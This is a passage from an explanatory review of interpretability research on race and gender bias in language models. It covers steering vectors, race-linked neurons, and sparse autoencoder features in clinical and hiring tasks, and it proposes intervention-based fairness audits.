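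Steering Llama towards "novice" more than halved its hiring rate, so the direction can affect its decisions. Yet without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired. A direction can therefore have a large effect under steering without being what separates a model's ordinary acceptances from its rejections.

### Labels, languages and places

A single direction may also be too simple a description of how a model represents race. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied individual neurons in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. They trained a probe to predict race or ethnicity, then searched for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe.

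They found many such neurons, which differed between models. Some corresponded to explicit labels such as "Black" or "Asian", and others to countries, languages or surnames. Several corresponded to colonialism or slavery.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. To find the neurons responsible, they reversed the effect of selected neurons and made it five times as strong. Doing this to the neurons for explicit labels eliminated each model's most common error and corrected between 75% and 100% of the affected guesses. Doing it to the neurons for languages and places left some of these errors, even though in Llama those neurons had been more active than the ones for explicit labels. A neuron's activity was therefore a poor guide to its effect on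 the answer.

The corrections may look better than they are because they were measured on patients the models had mislabelled. An edit that stops a model from answering "Asian" will correct the labels of white patients it had labelled as Asian, but it could also cause errors for Asian patients. Stronger edits disrupted the models' answers, and at 20 times the original strength, 63% of Qwen's responses were "Unknown". The models were also asked directly for a racial label, so the experiment doesn't show whether these neurons affect decisions about care.

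### Can a sparse autoencoder isolate race?

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. It approximates the activations h as Wz + b, where z lists how active each feature is. If one feature represented race and nothing else, an engineer could switch it off without changing the rest of the model's knowledge.

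Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, searched two Gemma-2 models for a feature that predicts whether a patient is Black. They used hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The best feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was active on "African American", on conditions more common among Black patients, and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

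Turning this feature up raised the share of patients whom the models rated as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 and 80 percentage points. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

Ahsan and Wallace's findings suggest that this intervention changes more than the patient's race, although they describe it as changing only race. A feature that responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration may carry information about violence as well as race, so turning it up could raise the predicted risk directly. The model's association between race and violence is troubling in itself, but the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from race alone.

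Switching the feature off helped with a simple task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition:

| Condition | Black patients without intervention | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off race-related features did little in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes or deciding whether to give pain medication. Switching off seven to nine of them changed the margin between "yes" and "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9%. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial difference in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, information about race may be more spread out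 and more entangled with clinical information.

Other attempts have also had mixed results. Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders to four layers of Gemma-3 and found no features that clearly represented race, although steering along the average racial difference had changed the model's decisions. Race may be spread over many features, or their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. Karvonen and Marks saw signs that when more race- and gender-related features affected a model's decisions in simple prompts, the model later had larger gaps in realistic ones. This could have been a useful early warning, but they drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

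Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from a model that matches images with text. They measured how far the mix of men and women in search results departed from the mix in the whole collection of celebrity photographs. The usual method, switching off the autoencoder features that best predict gender, raised this measure from 0.114 to 0.260. They then used the autoencoder only to find a gender direction and removed most of that direction from the original activations, which gave 0.079. Removing more of that direction lowered it to 0.035, but the AUC for the worst-served group fell from 0.75 to 0.63.

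Sparse autoencoders have therefore been more useful for finding associations nobody had thought to look for than for removing race or gender cleanly. An auditor could use one to discover that a model links Black patients with incarceration, then test that link with matched notes.

### Using an intervention as a fairness test

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require developers to show that adding demographic vectors inside a model doesn't systematically change its decisions. Such a rule would need to limit the strength of the vectors, because almost any model would fail if they were strong enough. A sensible audit would report results at a strength of 1, which corresponds to the average effect of changing the demographic cue, and at higher strengths. It would also test random vectors of the same length. If those flipped as many decisions, we could conclude little about race from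 the result.

Removing a feature is a more direct test of what a model does now. If editing a race direction closes a gap between groups, as it did in the hiring prompts, the original decisions probably depended on something along that direction, which a probe can't show. If editing changes nothing, the model may still use race, because it can represent the same information in other directions or get it again from another token.

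The data used to compute a race direction matters as much as how the model is edited. A direction computed from real Black and white applicants will also capture any average difference in experience between the two groups. Similarly, a direction computed from names can mix race with class.

No intervention can settle whether a model should use race or gender. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin falls below 13 grams per decilitre in men and 12 in women. If a model applies those thresholds, setting its gender feature midway between the male and female values might leave it with a single threshold of 12.5. It would then miss anaemia in a man with a level of 12.7 and wrongly diagnose it in a woman with a level of 12.3.
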